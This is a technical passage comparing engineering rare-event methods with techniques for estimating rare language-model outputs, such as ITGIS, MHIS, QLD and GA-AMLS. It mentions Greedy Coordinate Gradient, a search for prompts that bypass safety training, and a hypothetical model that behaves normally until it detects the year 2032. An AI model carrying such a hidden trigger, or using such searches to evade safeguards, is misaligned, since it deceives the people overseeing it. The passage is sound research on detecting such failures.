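Raising the chance of the whole set works much better. At every position, draw from the set with probability θ = 11/30 instead of 0.05, choosing uniformly within it. A draw with K tokens from the set has weight

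(0.05/θ)ᴷ · (0.95/(1 − θ))³⁰⁻ᴷ.

About 57% of the draws now fail. The relative variance of a single draw is about 4.7, so roughly 470 draws give a 10% error, compared with 9 × 10⁸ for plain sampling. Design-point sampling on a flat boundary needed about 540 draws for a probability of 10⁻⁶. Changing 0.05 to θ serves the same purpose as shifting the samples towards the design point, although it doesn't move them towards any particular input.

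Multilevel splitting also suits event A, with K as the score. A random input has K ≥ 3 with probability 0.19, and each further level, which requires one more token from the set, has a conditional probability between 0.09 and 0.33.

The calculation assumes someone knows the set. If each token from the set raises the target's logit by a fixed amount, a search can find the set by trying all 1,000 tokens at one position. A one-hot gradient could reveal the set in a single step, because the logit in this case is a sum of separate contributions, which makes the linear estimate exact.

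In event B, the model fails if the last three tokens are one specific triple, which has probability 10⁻⁹. Importance sampling is even easier here for someone who knows the triple. If every draw ends with it, the model fails on every draw and each draw has weight 10⁻⁹, so one draw gives the exact failure probability.

If the logit rises a little for each correct token, a search can find the triple one position at a time, in at most 3,000 runs. If the logit responds only to the complete triple, every other input gives the same margin. Splitting then has no intermediate levels to use, and changing a token affects the margin only if the other two are already correct. A search that never repeats a triple needs 500 million runs on average to find the right one. With Wu and Hilton's budget of 65,536 runs, it would succeed about once in 15,000 attempts.

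Event A becomes hard in the same way if the logit stays constant until K reaches 11. A random search would then need about nine million runs to find the first failure. Most failing inputs have exactly 11 tokens from the set, so changing the tokens in that first failure one at a time would show which ones matter. A first failure in event B would reveal the triple just as quickly.

Importance sampling can therefore still work without a design point, but it needs a graded signal if it learns about the network only by running it and has no information about where the failures are.

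Many events probably fall between these extremes. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target logit that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Averaged over the rest of the input, no token at either position gives a higher logit than any other. A sampler that treats the positions separately can favour the same token at both, but it then draws the 999 other matching pairs too rarely.

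Some evidence suggests that search fails in real transformers. Parulekar and Liu report that methods which search over tokens often find no triggering input for the rarest targets and so return estimates of zero. The logits may still have contained a graded signal, because a limited search can miss one.

### An event that no search can find

Wu and Hilton describe a more extreme case, a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits, and it was designed to prevent anyone from finding an input that produces a chosen output. The probability of a given output is still easy to estimate by treating the function as if it assigned outputs at random.

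With 30 uniform tokens, the estimate is 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 8.6 × 10⁻⁷⁸. There are 10⁹⁰ inputs and about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ outputs, so around 9 × 10¹² inputs should produce the chosen output. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, the true probability typically differs from the estimate by about one part in three million. Importance sampling would return 0, because it would never sample one of these inputs.

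A score is useful for splitting only if small changes to the input tend to preserve it. The number of output bits that match the chosen hash doesn't meet this condition, even though it takes many values between 0 and 256. Changing one token changes about half the output bits, so an input with 200 matching bits is no closer to success than any other.

The claim that nobody can invert SHA-256 is unproven and rests on the absence of a known attack. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. One of those standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, has versions that rely on SHA-256, which is some reason to think the example still holds.

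The estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for SHA-256 comes from knowing how the function works, and the probability of event B can be worked out the same way. Someone who could tell from the network's weights that it compares the last three tokens with a stored triple could deduce that the probability is 10⁻⁹ without finding a failing input. That makes planted triggers attractive as test problems. The SHA-256 estimate has a weaker basis because it assumes randomness that no feasible sample could check at this probability.

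### What engineers do with discrete problems

Reliability engineers could object that this comparison uses only their easiest problems. They also study systems whose outputs change discontinuously, systems that report only success or failure, and networks whose components either work or don't.

Vořechovský (2022), in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*, treats models that return only a category, for instance because a simulation breaks down for some inputs. The method classifies untested points by their distance from tested ones, and chooses each new test to classify as much of the remaining probability as possible. It needs no graded output, but it does need continuous inputs with a meaningful distance, and Vořechovský assumes that the failing region isn't scattered over too many tiny pieces. Event A can violate that assumption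 after the Gaussian mapping. If the 50 tokens have scattered numbers, they occupy up to 50 separate intervals at each position, and the failing region breaks into an enormous number of pieces. If they are numbered 1 to 50, they form one interval, u ≤ −1.645, but only someone who already knows which tokens are in the set can number them this way.

Networks resemble text more closely because their inputs are also discrete. In a power grid, each component works or fails at random, and the grid's failure probability is a sum over all combinations of component states.

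Chan and colleagues show that standard multilevel splitting can fail badly when inputs are discrete. Their simplest example is a single variable with seven possible states and a failure probability of 10⁻⁵. The standard algorithm multiplies its estimate by 0.1 at each level, but when many points share the threshold value, the true fraction of points that reach it is larger. Over 1,000 runs, the average estimate was 97.8% too low. In a second version, the probability drops by a factor of 600 between two neighbouring states. A sample of 1,000 points contains only one or two beyond the gap, so the threshold stops moving and the algorithm never finishes.

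The remedy is to move the threshold past the tied points and keep sampling until enough points lie beyond it. The average error fell to 3.5% in the first version, which took about 6,000 evaluations, and to 2.4% in the second, which took about 45,000. The method still needs intermediate values. In another example, where a single component decides the outcome and 99.9% of all draws give the same value of g, it performed much like plain sampling. Event B with an ungraded logit is the same situation with a far larger gap.

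Chan and colleagues also test a problem that resembles event A. The rare event is at least four successes in n independent trials, each succeeding with probability 0.001. The binomial formula gives the exact probability, so the reference value has no sampling error.

| Trials | Exact probability | Average evaluations | Plain sampling for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ | 82,300 | 3.58 × 10⁹ |
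| 50 | 2.22 × 10⁻⁷ | 37,700 | 2.30 × 10⁸ |
| 75 | 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ | 26,800 | 2.17 × 10⁷ |
| 100 | 3.63 × 10⁻⁶ | 20,900 | 2.38 × 10⁶ |

The average estimates differed from the exact values by 2% to 5%, and single runs varied by 14% to 34%. Discrete inputs are clearly no obstacle in themselves. But the sampler in this test benefits from a few states being very common. With 25 trials, 97.5% of all draws contain no successes, so the algorithm can exclude that one state and focus on the rest. An input of 30 uniformly random tokens is unlikely ever to appear twice, so excluding inputs already seen would not help. Even in the binomial problem, the advantage shrinks as the number of states grows. With 100 trials, the sampler accepted only 0.2% of its proposals at the fourth level.

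Many network problems are also what engineers call coherent, meaning that repairing a component never makes the system fail. If a grid still delivers power with three lines down, it also does so with any two of those three down, so one evaluation settles the result for many other states. *Bayesian improved cross entropy method with categorical mixture models* (Chan, Papaioannou and Straub, 2023) compares three leading families of methods for connectivity problems, and all three families need coherence. Text is not coherent in this sense, because one token is not in general a repaired version of another, and a second "not" can undo the first.

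Some engineering systems lack coherence too. In power grids and water networks, flow follows physical laws, so losing one line can reduce the load on another. Engineers still use sampling methods such as subset simulation and adaptive importance sampling on these systems, so monotone behaviour isn't essential. But the systems do have a meaningful measure of performance and a small number of states per component. One of Chan and colleagues' test networks has 39 nodes that each work or fail, and the network fails when its efficiency drops below 30% of its undamaged value. Efficiency falls in jumps, but a network at 35% is usually more damaged than one at 80%.

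The small number of states matters a great deal for learning a sampling distribution. Chan and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which starts from ordinary draws and gives more weight to those with lower g. For each component d and state i, it sets the new sampling probability to

v(d, i) = (total weight of the draws with component d in state i) / (total weight of all draws).

It then samples from the new distribution and repeats the process. Event A needs this kind of change, since it would gradually raise the chance of the 50 tokens at every position. However, a state that doesn't appear in the sample gets probability 0 and can't be sampled in later rounds, so the final distribution may miss part of the failing region.

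The sampler occasionally loses one of the states of a two-state component because that state never appears in the sample, but it routinely loses tokens this way. In 1,000 uniform draws from a vocabulary of 1,000, each token has a 37% chance of never appearing at a given position. After one update, only about 63% of the tokens remain at each of the 30 positions, so the sampler can reach only 0.63³⁰, or about one in a million, of the inputs that fail in event A.

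Chan and colleagues prevent this by adding a constant b to the count of every state, and suggest 5 or 10 for about 1,000 draws. With b = 5 and two states, the data determine 99% of the new distribution. With 1,000 possible tokens, the added counts total 5,000, so 1,000 draws determine only a sixth of the distribution and the sampler learns slowly. In the 2023 paper, they also replace the single distribution with a mixture of several, so that the input's components can depend on each other. A mixture could represent the event in which the last two tokens match, but covering every matching pair might take up to 1,000 distributions, each with its own probabilities to learn.

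Wu and Hilton's vocabulary has 48,262 tokens, so no practical sample could include every token at every position. A sampler for text therefore has to score most tokens without trying them. The one-hot gradient makes this possible, though its scores contain errors.

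## How well does searching over token sequences estimate a rare output?

Wu and Hilton use the one-hot gradient in two importance samplers that work on tokens without turning them into Gaussian variables. The first changes token probabilities separately at each position. The second moves between sequences by changing one token at a time.

### ITGIS: a new distribution at each position

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, or ITGIS, keeps the positions independent, as they are in the benchmark's inputs. Let fᵢ(b) be the original probability of token b at position i, and let G(i, b) again be the derivative of the target's logit with respect to that token's one-hot entry. ITGIS averages G(i, b) over many inputs to get a score sᵢ(b), and then draws position i from

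hᵢ(b) = fᵢ(b) · exp(sᵢ(b)/T) / Σ_c fᵢ(c) · exp(sᵢ(c)/T).

Tokens that tend to raise the target's logit become more likely. The temperature T controls how strongly the scores affect these probabilities, and is separate from the temperature used to sample the model's output. The average in sᵢ(b) is taken over inputs drawn from h, so the method must repeatedly draw inputs, average their gradients and recompute h.

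The usual weight f(x)/h(x) is now a product over token positions. It uses the exact probabilities used to draw the tokens, so a misleading gradient makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. ITGIS also never gives a possible token probability 0, whereas the engineers' cross-entropy method can give probability 0 to a possible state that is missing from its sample.

Event A illustrates the effect of the temperature. The model fails if at least 11 of 30 tokens belong to a set of 50, and this happens with probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose each token from the set adds 1 to the target's logit, so that the score is 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others.

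| Temperature | Chance of a token from the set | Draws that fail | Draws for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 5% | 1 in 9 million | 9 × 10⁸ |
| 1 | 12.5% | 1 in 1,500 | 170,000 |
| 0.417 | 36.7% | 57% | 470 |
| 0.3 | 59.6% | 99.7% | 14,000 |
| 0.2 | 88.7% | Nearly all | 5 × 10¹² |

At a temperature of 0.417, ITGIS finds the distribution that worked well for event A earlier, without using a list of the tokens in the set. At 0.2, nearly every draw is a failure, but the estimate is far worse than one from plain sampling. The draws contain about 27 tokens from the set, while most failures under plain sampling contain exactly 11. Because ITGIS rarely draws these more probable failures, its estimate from 65,536 draws would typically be more than a million times too low.

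The closest engineering relative is importance sampling centred on the design point. Applying the same formula to Gaussian inputs with a linear score a·u gives

φₙ(u) · exp(a·u/T) ∝ φₙ(u − a/T),

which is the original Gaussian moved by a/T. For the flat boundary at distance β, setting T = 1/β puts the centre exactly on the design point. So ITGIS does to tokens what the engineers' shift does to Gaussian variables. In place of a direction it has a table of scores, with 30,000 entries in this example, and in place of a distance it has the temperature. No particular input corresponds to the point at the end of the shift.

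### When two tokens have to match

ITGIS can't represent a preference for combinations of tokens. In Wu and Hilton's example, where the last two tokens have to match, 1,000 equally likely tokens give a match with probability 1/1,000. Suppose a sampler draws the two tokens independently, with probabilities h₁(b) and h₂(b). The relative variance of a single draw is

10⁻⁶ · Σ_b 1/(h₁(b)h₂(b)) − 1,

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The sum is smallest when every probability is 1/1,000, which gives a relative variance of 999. But that is plain sampling. However the sampler adjusts the two positions, it can't do better than leaving them alone.

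The gradient contains the missing information, but ITGIS averages it away. Suppose the network computes the logit as the dot product of the last two tokens' one-hot vectors, which is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. If the second-last token is "cat", the gradient at the last position is 1 for "cat" and 0 for every other token, so it identifies the one replacement that works. Across random inputs, each token is equally likely to be that replacement, so every token's score averages 1/1,000 and ITGIS leaves the sampling distribution unchanged.

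This matters more as the event becomes rarer. If three separate pairs have to match, the probability is 10⁻⁹, and any sampler that draws each position independently needs at least 10¹¹ draws to estimate it with a 10% error.

Engineers meet the same limitation when components fail in combination. Chan and colleagues use a network of five components that fails if component 3 fails, if 1 and 2 both fail, or if 4 and 5 both fail. A single distribution that treats the components as independent fitted the failures poorly. A mixture of three such distributions was enough, and adding more did not help. The event with three matching pairs might need a mixture of up to 10⁹ distributions.

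### MHIS: a walk through whole sequences

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, or MHIS, scores the entire input. It aims to sample from

h(x) = f(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/T) / Z,

where Mₜ(x) is the target's logit and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If every token contributes separately to the logit, this is the same distribution that ITGIS uses. If tokens interact, h can favour every matching pair at once.

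Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, because computing Z exactly means adding up all possible inputs. MHIS therefore builds a Markov chain. From the current sequence x, it

1. picks a position at random;
2. computes the gradient there and draws a replacement token, favouring those with high derivatives;
3. moves to the new sequence x′ with probability min(1, h(x′)φ(x | x′) / (h(x)φ(x′ | x))), and otherwise stays at x.

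Here φ(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x, and Z cancels from the ratio. The idea for the proposals comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for prompts that get around a model's safety training. MHIS needs the third step because it has to visit inputs in the right proportions, whereas Greedy Coordinate Gradient only has to find one prompt that works. A poor gradient leads to more rejected moves, but in the long run the chain still samples from h.

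Each failing input on the walk has weight f(x)/h(x) = Z · exp(−Mₜ(x)/T), so the final estimate requires Z. Z is the average of exp(Mₜ/T) over ordinary inputs, and it can be hard to estimate. For the event with three matching pairs, suppose each match adds 1 to the logit. At a temperature of 0.145, each pair matches in half of the draws from h, and all three match in an eighth of them. If Z were known and the draws were independent, 700 draws would give a 10% error, compared with 10¹¹ draws for ITGIS. The true Z is about 8, but a sample of 65,536 ordinary inputs would usually contain no input with two or more matching pairs. It would then give a Z of about 4, which would make the final estimate half the correct value.

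The chain can be used to estimate Z, since the average of exp(−Mₜ/T) over h is 1/Z. This works only if the chain also spends time among ordinary inputs, because a chain that never left the failing region would give a failure probability of 1. Successive sequences differ by at most one token, so a thousand steps contain much less information than a thousand independent draws.

Reliability engineers use Markov chains in much the same way. The chains make the moves in multilevel splitting, and Chan and colleagues mention another common approach, in which a chain explores the failing region and the engineer then builds a sampling distribution to resemble that region. In standard normal space, the length of the chain's steps can be adjusted. For tokens, the closest equivalent of a short step is changing one position, and the gradient's ranking of possible replacements is used in place of a direction.

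Markov chain samplers for other discrete problems also use a set of neighbours instead of a distance. One version described in *Importance is Important* (2023) evaluates every neighbour of the current state before each move. With 30 tokens and a vocabulary of 1,000, each move would take 29,970 model runs, so Wu and Hilton's budget would allow two moves. Using the gradient instead approximates this scan with little compute.

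### The first results on the benchmark

In Wu and Hilton's 2024 tests, both search methods did better than the two methods that work from a model's activations or logits. Of those two, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) came third overall, and the other, which treats the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit as Gaussian, was barely better than a constant guess. Plain sampling scored the same as a constant guess because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them.

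ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, though the order varied between input distributions. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* attributes the effect of size to interactions between tokens. Larger models are harder to approximate as linear functions, and their behaviour is more likely to depend on how tokens combine, which would account for MHIS's gains. ITGIS may do better on small models because the two sampling distributions are nearly the same when tokens contribute almost separately, and ITGIS has independent draws and exact weights.

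Parulekar and Liu reran both methods in 2026, using Wu and Hilton's temperatures but a different score and no fitted curve. Lower scores are better, and their results follow the same pattern.

| Layers | ITGIS, average loss | MHIS, average loss | Distributions on which ITGIS did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 456 | 6 of 8 |
| 2 | 443 | 453 | 6 of 8 |
| 4 | 707 | 380 | 2 of 8 |

Which method had the lower loss depended on the distribution as well as on model size. MHIS did better on hex and colon for all three models, and ITGIS did better on camel and spanish. On the other four distributions, the better method changed between the two-layer and four-layer models. If interactions between tokens are the reason, they must depend on the kind of text as much as on the number of layers. The table covers only three small models, so it can't show whether MHIS would keep its lead in larger ones.

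The 2024 result that search beats activation methods has held up less well. Parulekar and Liu corrected an error in the public code for QLD. With their scoring, QLD did better on average than both search methods at every model size.

### Why the estimates fall to zero

ITGIS and MHIS often return an estimate of exactly 0 on the rarest targets. Parulekar and Liu's scatterplots show these cases as a row of crosses along the bottom but don't give a count. Every target in the benchmark appeared at least once in Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs, so inputs that produce these targets exist, even though the search found none.

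Even an unbiased estimator can give too low an estimate on most runs. If 99 out of every 100 runs find no failing input and return 0, the remaining runs must average 100 times the true probability. A developer who runs the method once will most likely get 0.

When the search misses only some of the failures, the error is harder to notice than when the estimate is zero, because with a zero the developer can at least see that the search found nothing. In Chan and colleagues' network of five components, component 3 fails with probability 1/1,000, so a first sample of 1,000 draws has a 37% chance of containing no failure of that component. The standard cross-entropy method then never samples one, and its estimate is about a third too low, though nothing in the output would look wrong.

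Some zeros may come from targets with no graded signal, for which h stays close to f and both methods turn into plain sampling. ITGIS and MHIS can also fail when the logit is graded, because they raise the target's logit, while the output depends on its margin over the other logits. If the tokens that raise the target's logit raise a rival's just as much, the sampler will reach inputs where the target's logit is very high but the model still outputs the rival.

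The temperature could also be wrong for a particular target, though rarity alone needn't cause this. In event A, a temperature of 0.48 suits a threshold of 9 tokens (probability 1.1 × 10⁻⁵) and still works for a threshold of 13 (probability 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰), where about 1,900 draws give a 10% error. But if each token added half a unit to the logit, only about three of 65,536 draws would fail at that temperature. Parulekar and Liu's scatterplots can't distinguish between these explanations.

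Better search might remove some of the zeros. The Alignment Research Center describes its two samplers as relatively simple and says more advanced ones, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, may have outperformed them. It didn't try these because it was more interested in methods that don't need to find a failing input.

### What search needs from the problem

The success of ITGIS and MHIS in 2024 is good evidence that many rare outputs in these models have a graded signal, because neither method could have done better than plain sampling if the logits had contained no information about which inputs to search. However, the evidence comes from models with at most four layers, given unconnected tokens. The signal could be weaker when a behaviour depends on the meaning of a whole passage.

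Both methods need exact input probabilities, which Parulekar and Liu count as a drawback, although the benchmark supplies them. ITGIS can't be defined without independent positions. The MHIS chain needs only the ratio f(x′)/f(x), but even that is hard to get for real prompts. If another language model generates the prompts, changing an early word alters the probability of every later one, so each proposed move requires recalculating them. For messages typed by people, there is no formula for f. Liu and colleagues work on a different problem, in which the randomness is in the text the model generates, so the model provides the probabilities.

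A more fundamental problem is that search has to find a failing input. When it does, developers can read the input and use it in training. The Alignment Research Center notes that training a model to lower such an estimate is essentially adversarial training, in which developers look for bad cases and train on them. That doesn't help with a failure nobody can find. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, and argued that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising than those that treat it as a black box. ITGIS and MHIS do use gradients from inside the model, but only to choose the next text to try.

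## Can a model's activations supply the missing geometry?

A language model first turns its tokens into vectors, and every later layer computes with vectors. An activation is any vector that a network computes internally for a given input. In Wu and Hilton's three models, the activation that determines the next token has 512 entries regardless of the input, and unlike a token, it can change by a small amount.

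### The region where the target wins

Just before the output, a step called LayerNorm shifts and rescales the activation so that its 512 entries have mean 0 and variance 1. The last layer has a fixed vector wᵢ for each token i, and computes the token's logit as the dot product wᵢ·v, where v is the rescaled activation. The target t beats token i when (wₜ − wᵢ)·v > 0, so the logit margin is

m(v) = min over i ≠ t of (wₜ − wᵢ)·v.

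Setting g = −m gives a limit-state function of the continuous vector v. It changes gradually as v moves and has a gradient everywhere except where the strongest rival changes. The arbitrary numbering of the vocabulary no longer matters, because the trained network determines the vectors.

This function is simpler than many in engineering. Each of the 48,261 rivals contributes one flat boundary, and the target ranks first in the region on the right side of all of them. That region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Unlike the region for the four-branch function, it has no separate pieces for a method to miss, and any point outside it has exactly one nearest point in it. The set where m exceeds some lower threshold is also convex, so multilevel splitting on v couldn't lose a separate region at any level.

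The distribution of v is harder to handle. Engineers choose a formula for the distribution of their inputs and can transform them to Gaussian variables. Nobody has such a formula for v, only samples from running the model. The usual substitute is whitening. Given the sample mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, one picks a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ and sets

u = A⁻¹(v − μ).

The coordinates of u are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. If they were also independent and Gaussian, u would be in standard normal space, and the shortest vector u* in the target's region would be the design point. Because the region is convex, all of it would lie beyond the plane through u* perpendicular to that vector, so FORM's Φ(−|u*|) would be an upper bound on the target's probability. But whitening doesn't make the coordinates Gaussian, so the target's probability under real activations may exceed this bound.

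Wu and Hilton's simplest method, Gaussian Logit Difference, barely beat a constant guess in 2024. Instead of the vector, it uses only the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and fits a Gaussian to the gaps in a random sample. If their mean is six standard deviations below zero, the estimate is roughly Φ(−6), or 10⁻⁹. The steel bar's failure probability came from the same calculation, but the bar's margin was exactly Gaussian because it was the difference of two Gaussian variables. The logit gap depends on the largest of thousands of logits, so it need not be Gaussian, and a sample of 65,536 rarely reaches much beyond four standard deviations, too few to check the fit at six.

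### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Quadratic Logit Decomposition, or QLD, takes its tail from recombined samples instead of a formula. It whitens n activations and finds u*, the shortest whitened vector for which the model outputs the target. The Alignment Research Center describes u* as the most likely activation under a Gaussian distribution, given that the model outputs the target, which is also what a design point is. (The coding error that Parulekar and Liu corrected was in the search for u*, which had rejected points that only just satisfied a constraint.)

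QLD then splits each whitened activation into a part a along the direction of u* and a remainder b perpendicular to it. It pairs every a with every b, including those from different inputs, and counts how many of the sums fall in the target's region S:

estimate = (number of pairs (i, j) with a⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ʲ⁾ in S) / n².

With n = 65,536, there are 2³² pairs (about 4.3 billion), as many as the runs used for the benchmark's reference probabilities. The pairs carry less information than the runs because each a and each b appears in 65,536 pairs.

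QLD can count the pairs that land in the region without checking them one at a time. For a fixed b, the possible sums lie on a line parallel to u*, and a line crosses a convex region in a single interval. So QLD sorts the values of a once, solves for the interval for each b, and looks up how many values fall inside. The method is similar to line sampling, but it uses the observed values of a instead of the exact Gaussian probability along each line. QLD therefore doesn't need the activations to be Gaussian, but it can't extend beyond the largest a in its sample.

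As a result, QLD would do badly on the engineers' easiest problem. If the region were everything beyond a flat plane at distance 4.75, a, the part along u*, would alone determine whether a sample fell in the region, so recombining it with different values of b would add nothing. A set of 65,536 samples would contain a large enough a only about 6% of the time, the same as with plain sampling. Splitting along a direction at 45 degrees to u* would work much better, because a and b could share the distance. Each would have to reach only about 3.4 standard deviations, and about 25 of the 65,536 samples would do so in each part.

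The Alignment Research Center says that for QLD to perform well, a and b should be independent and each should contribute about half of what the output needs. The center chose u* after trying several other directions. u* works in practice, which suggests that the region around it is far from a half-space. Moving along u* probably raises the target above most of its rivals, while b still has to keep the rest below it.

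### Why uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other

Whitening guarantees that a and b are uncorrelated, but QLD requires them to be independent. Two small examples, with b reduced to a single number, show the errors that can result when a and b are uncorrelated but dependent.

Suppose the pair (a, b) takes the values (√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2) and (0, −√2), each a quarter of the time. Then a and b each have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated. If the model outputs the target only when a + b is at least 2.5, it never does so, because the largest possible sum is about 1.41. But QLD would give a probability of about 6%, because recombination produces (√2, √2) in one case out of 16.

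Now suppose (a, b) is (0, 0) in 99% of cases, and otherwise one of the four points (±10, ±10) with equal probability. The means, variances and correlation are the same as before. The target wins when both parts equal 10, which happens 0.25% of the time. Recombination treats the two large values as independent and estimates 0.0025%, a hundred times too low.

On the benchmark, Parulekar and Liu found that QLD's estimates are mostly too high, as in the first example, and that its errors are largest for the rarest targets. They attribute this to dependence between activation coordinates that remains after whitening. In transformers, a few coordinates vary far more than the rest, and whitening equalises their variances without changing how their extreme values occur together.

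### Multilevel splitting on activations

Multilevel splitting requires an input that can change in small steps and a score that measures progress. Image classifiers have both, since pixel values are nearly continuous. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimated how often random changes to an image cause a classifier to misclassify it. The score was the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit.

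Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier researchers had specified 500 properties for this network, and exact verification had shown that it violates 172 of them for at least one input. Splitting found violations of all 172 in about three seconds per property. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ inputs took about three minutes per property and missed eight. The two methods also agreed on larger image classifiers wherever failures were common enough to check. Images with more pixels needed more random moves per level, and Webb and colleagues suggested that using gradients to guide the moves could reduce the number.

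Parulekar and Liu adapted the method to language models as Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting, or GA-AMLS. It moves activations instead of texts and uses the logit margin as its score. It works on the activation just before LayerNorm, so that moved points don't have to satisfy LayerNorm's constraint. For each target, it starts with 2,000 of 65,536 whitened activations from random inputs. At each level, it keeps the roughly 40% of points with the highest margins and copies them to get back to 2,000. It then tries to move each point 900 times, rejecting any move that would take the point's margin below the threshold.

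Reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels. Each move requires running only the last step of the network, because no text has to pass through the earlier layers.

The moves need a probability density π for whitened activations, called the prior, because otherwise the points would drift to places that the model never visits. GA-AMLS proposes

u′ = u + h∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ,

where h is the step size and ξ is standard Gaussian noise. This is a Langevin move. A further accept-or-reject test, like the one in MHIS, makes the points follow π above the current threshold. The gradient is that of the prior, not of the margin, so it pulls the points back towards typical activations. Only the rising threshold pushes them towards the target.

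Parulekar and Liu's default prior gives each of the 512 coordinates an independent Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. This distribution looks like a Gaussian near its centre but has much heavier tails, which get heavier with fewer degrees of freedom. The pull towards zero on a coordinate with value u is −u under a Gaussian prior and −6u/(5 + u²) under the default. At u = 5.2, the Gaussian pull is more than five times as strong.

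In tuning runs on more frequent targets, Gaussian priors typically had about five times the loss of matching Student-t priors. Random moves without a gradient had about twice the loss of Langevin moves, even with twice as many steps.

GA-AMLS also makes the independence assumption that causes problems for QLD. QLD assumes that two parts of the activation are independent, while GA-AMLS's default prior assumes that all 512 coordinates are. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this, but argue that the assumption is at least explicit and replaceable. They tested what happens when it changes.

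### How far are the activations from Gaussian?

Parulekar and Liu tested the two-layer model on three input distributions (hex, colon and english), with 12 difficult targets per distribution. They ran GA-AMLS once per target with each prior and counted the estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. The other columns in the table below are calculations for a single coordinate.

| Prior for each coordinate | Variance | Chance of exceeding 5.2 | Hex targets at least 1,000 times too low |
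|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 92% (11 of 12) |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 1.25 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 50% (6 of 12) |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1.67 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 8% (1 of 12) |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 3 | 6.9 × 10⁻³ | About 0% |

Whitened hex activations are not standard normal in the regions that matter for these targets. An engineer who assumed they were, and fully trusted the design point, would have underestimated most of the risks by a factor of at least a thousand. The choice of prior made little difference on colon and english. That doesn't show that their activations are Gaussian, because the count ignores errors smaller than a factor of a thousand.

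Parulekar and Liu conclude that the prior needs heavy tails. But if their experiment kept the scale of each Student-t distribution at 1, as their published algorithm does, the priors with heavier tails also had larger variances, while whitened activations have variance 1. With 5 degrees of freedom, the variance is 1.67. A Gaussian with that variance exceeds 5.2 with probability 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, 280 times as often as a standard Gaussian. Some of the improvement on hex could therefore come from a prior that is too wide. Rescaling every prior to variance 1 would separate the two explanations. The Student-t prior with 5 degrees of freedom would then exceed 5.2 with probability 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, still far more often than a standard Gaussian.

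A single coordinate also overstates the difference for most directions. For a flat boundary at distance 5.2 whose direction is spread evenly over all 512 coordinates, the default prior gives a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 1.7 × 10⁻³ for a single coordinate, because the sum of many independent Student-t variables is close to Gaussian. The estimate depends on the angle between the target's direction and the coordinate axes because a product of Student-t densities, unlike a Gaussian density, changes under rotation. Those axes are partly arbitrary, since any rotation of whitened coordinates is also white.

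A Student-t distribution in which all coordinates share one random scale doesn't have this problem. An extreme draw from it is extreme in many coordinates at once, as in the second example for QLD, and the chance of exceeding 5.2 is 1.7 × 10⁻³ in every direction. With this prior, none of the 12 hex estimates was a thousand times too low, while one was under the default. A change in one target, with one run each, is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the geometry.

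Parulekar and Liu conclude that the prior is a more plausible cause of the bad estimates than the other possible cause, poor mixing. Poor mixing would mean that 900 moves per level weren't enough for the points to spread out, and they found little sign of it. The proportion of accepted moves was close to the theoretical optimum of 57%, even in runs that ended far too low. In the runs they examined, the correlation between a point's current score and its earlier ones died away within tens of moves, far fewer than the 900 at each level.

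These checks can't rule out a region that no point ever reached, because points that move freely within one region look well mixed. On the rescaled activation v, convexity would rule out such a region. But GA-AMLS works on the activation before LayerNorm, and LayerNorm's division by the activation's spread can split the intermediate levels into separate parts.

The errors are consistent from run to run, as expected from a wrong prior. Parulekar and Liu ran 264 targets five times each, and differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variation in the logarithm of the error. A developer who repeated an estimate to check it would probably get nearly the same wrong number.

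### Activations that no text produces

A language model with a limited input length has finitely many possible inputs, so the activations it can produce form a finite set of points. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformer language models almost surely give different activations to different texts. They found no two texts with the same activation in billions of comparisons on six models, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from its activations. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarises the proof for the last token's activation, and notes that the proof assumes real numbers, while actual models compute with limited precision.

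Moving from text to activations therefore loses no information about the input. But the activations that real inputs produce are extremely sparse. The earlier example of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000 has 10⁹⁰ possible inputs, while a cube in 512 dimensions has about 10¹⁵⁴ corners. An activation that QLD assembles from two inputs, or that GA-AMLS reaches by small moves, will almost never match the activation of any text.

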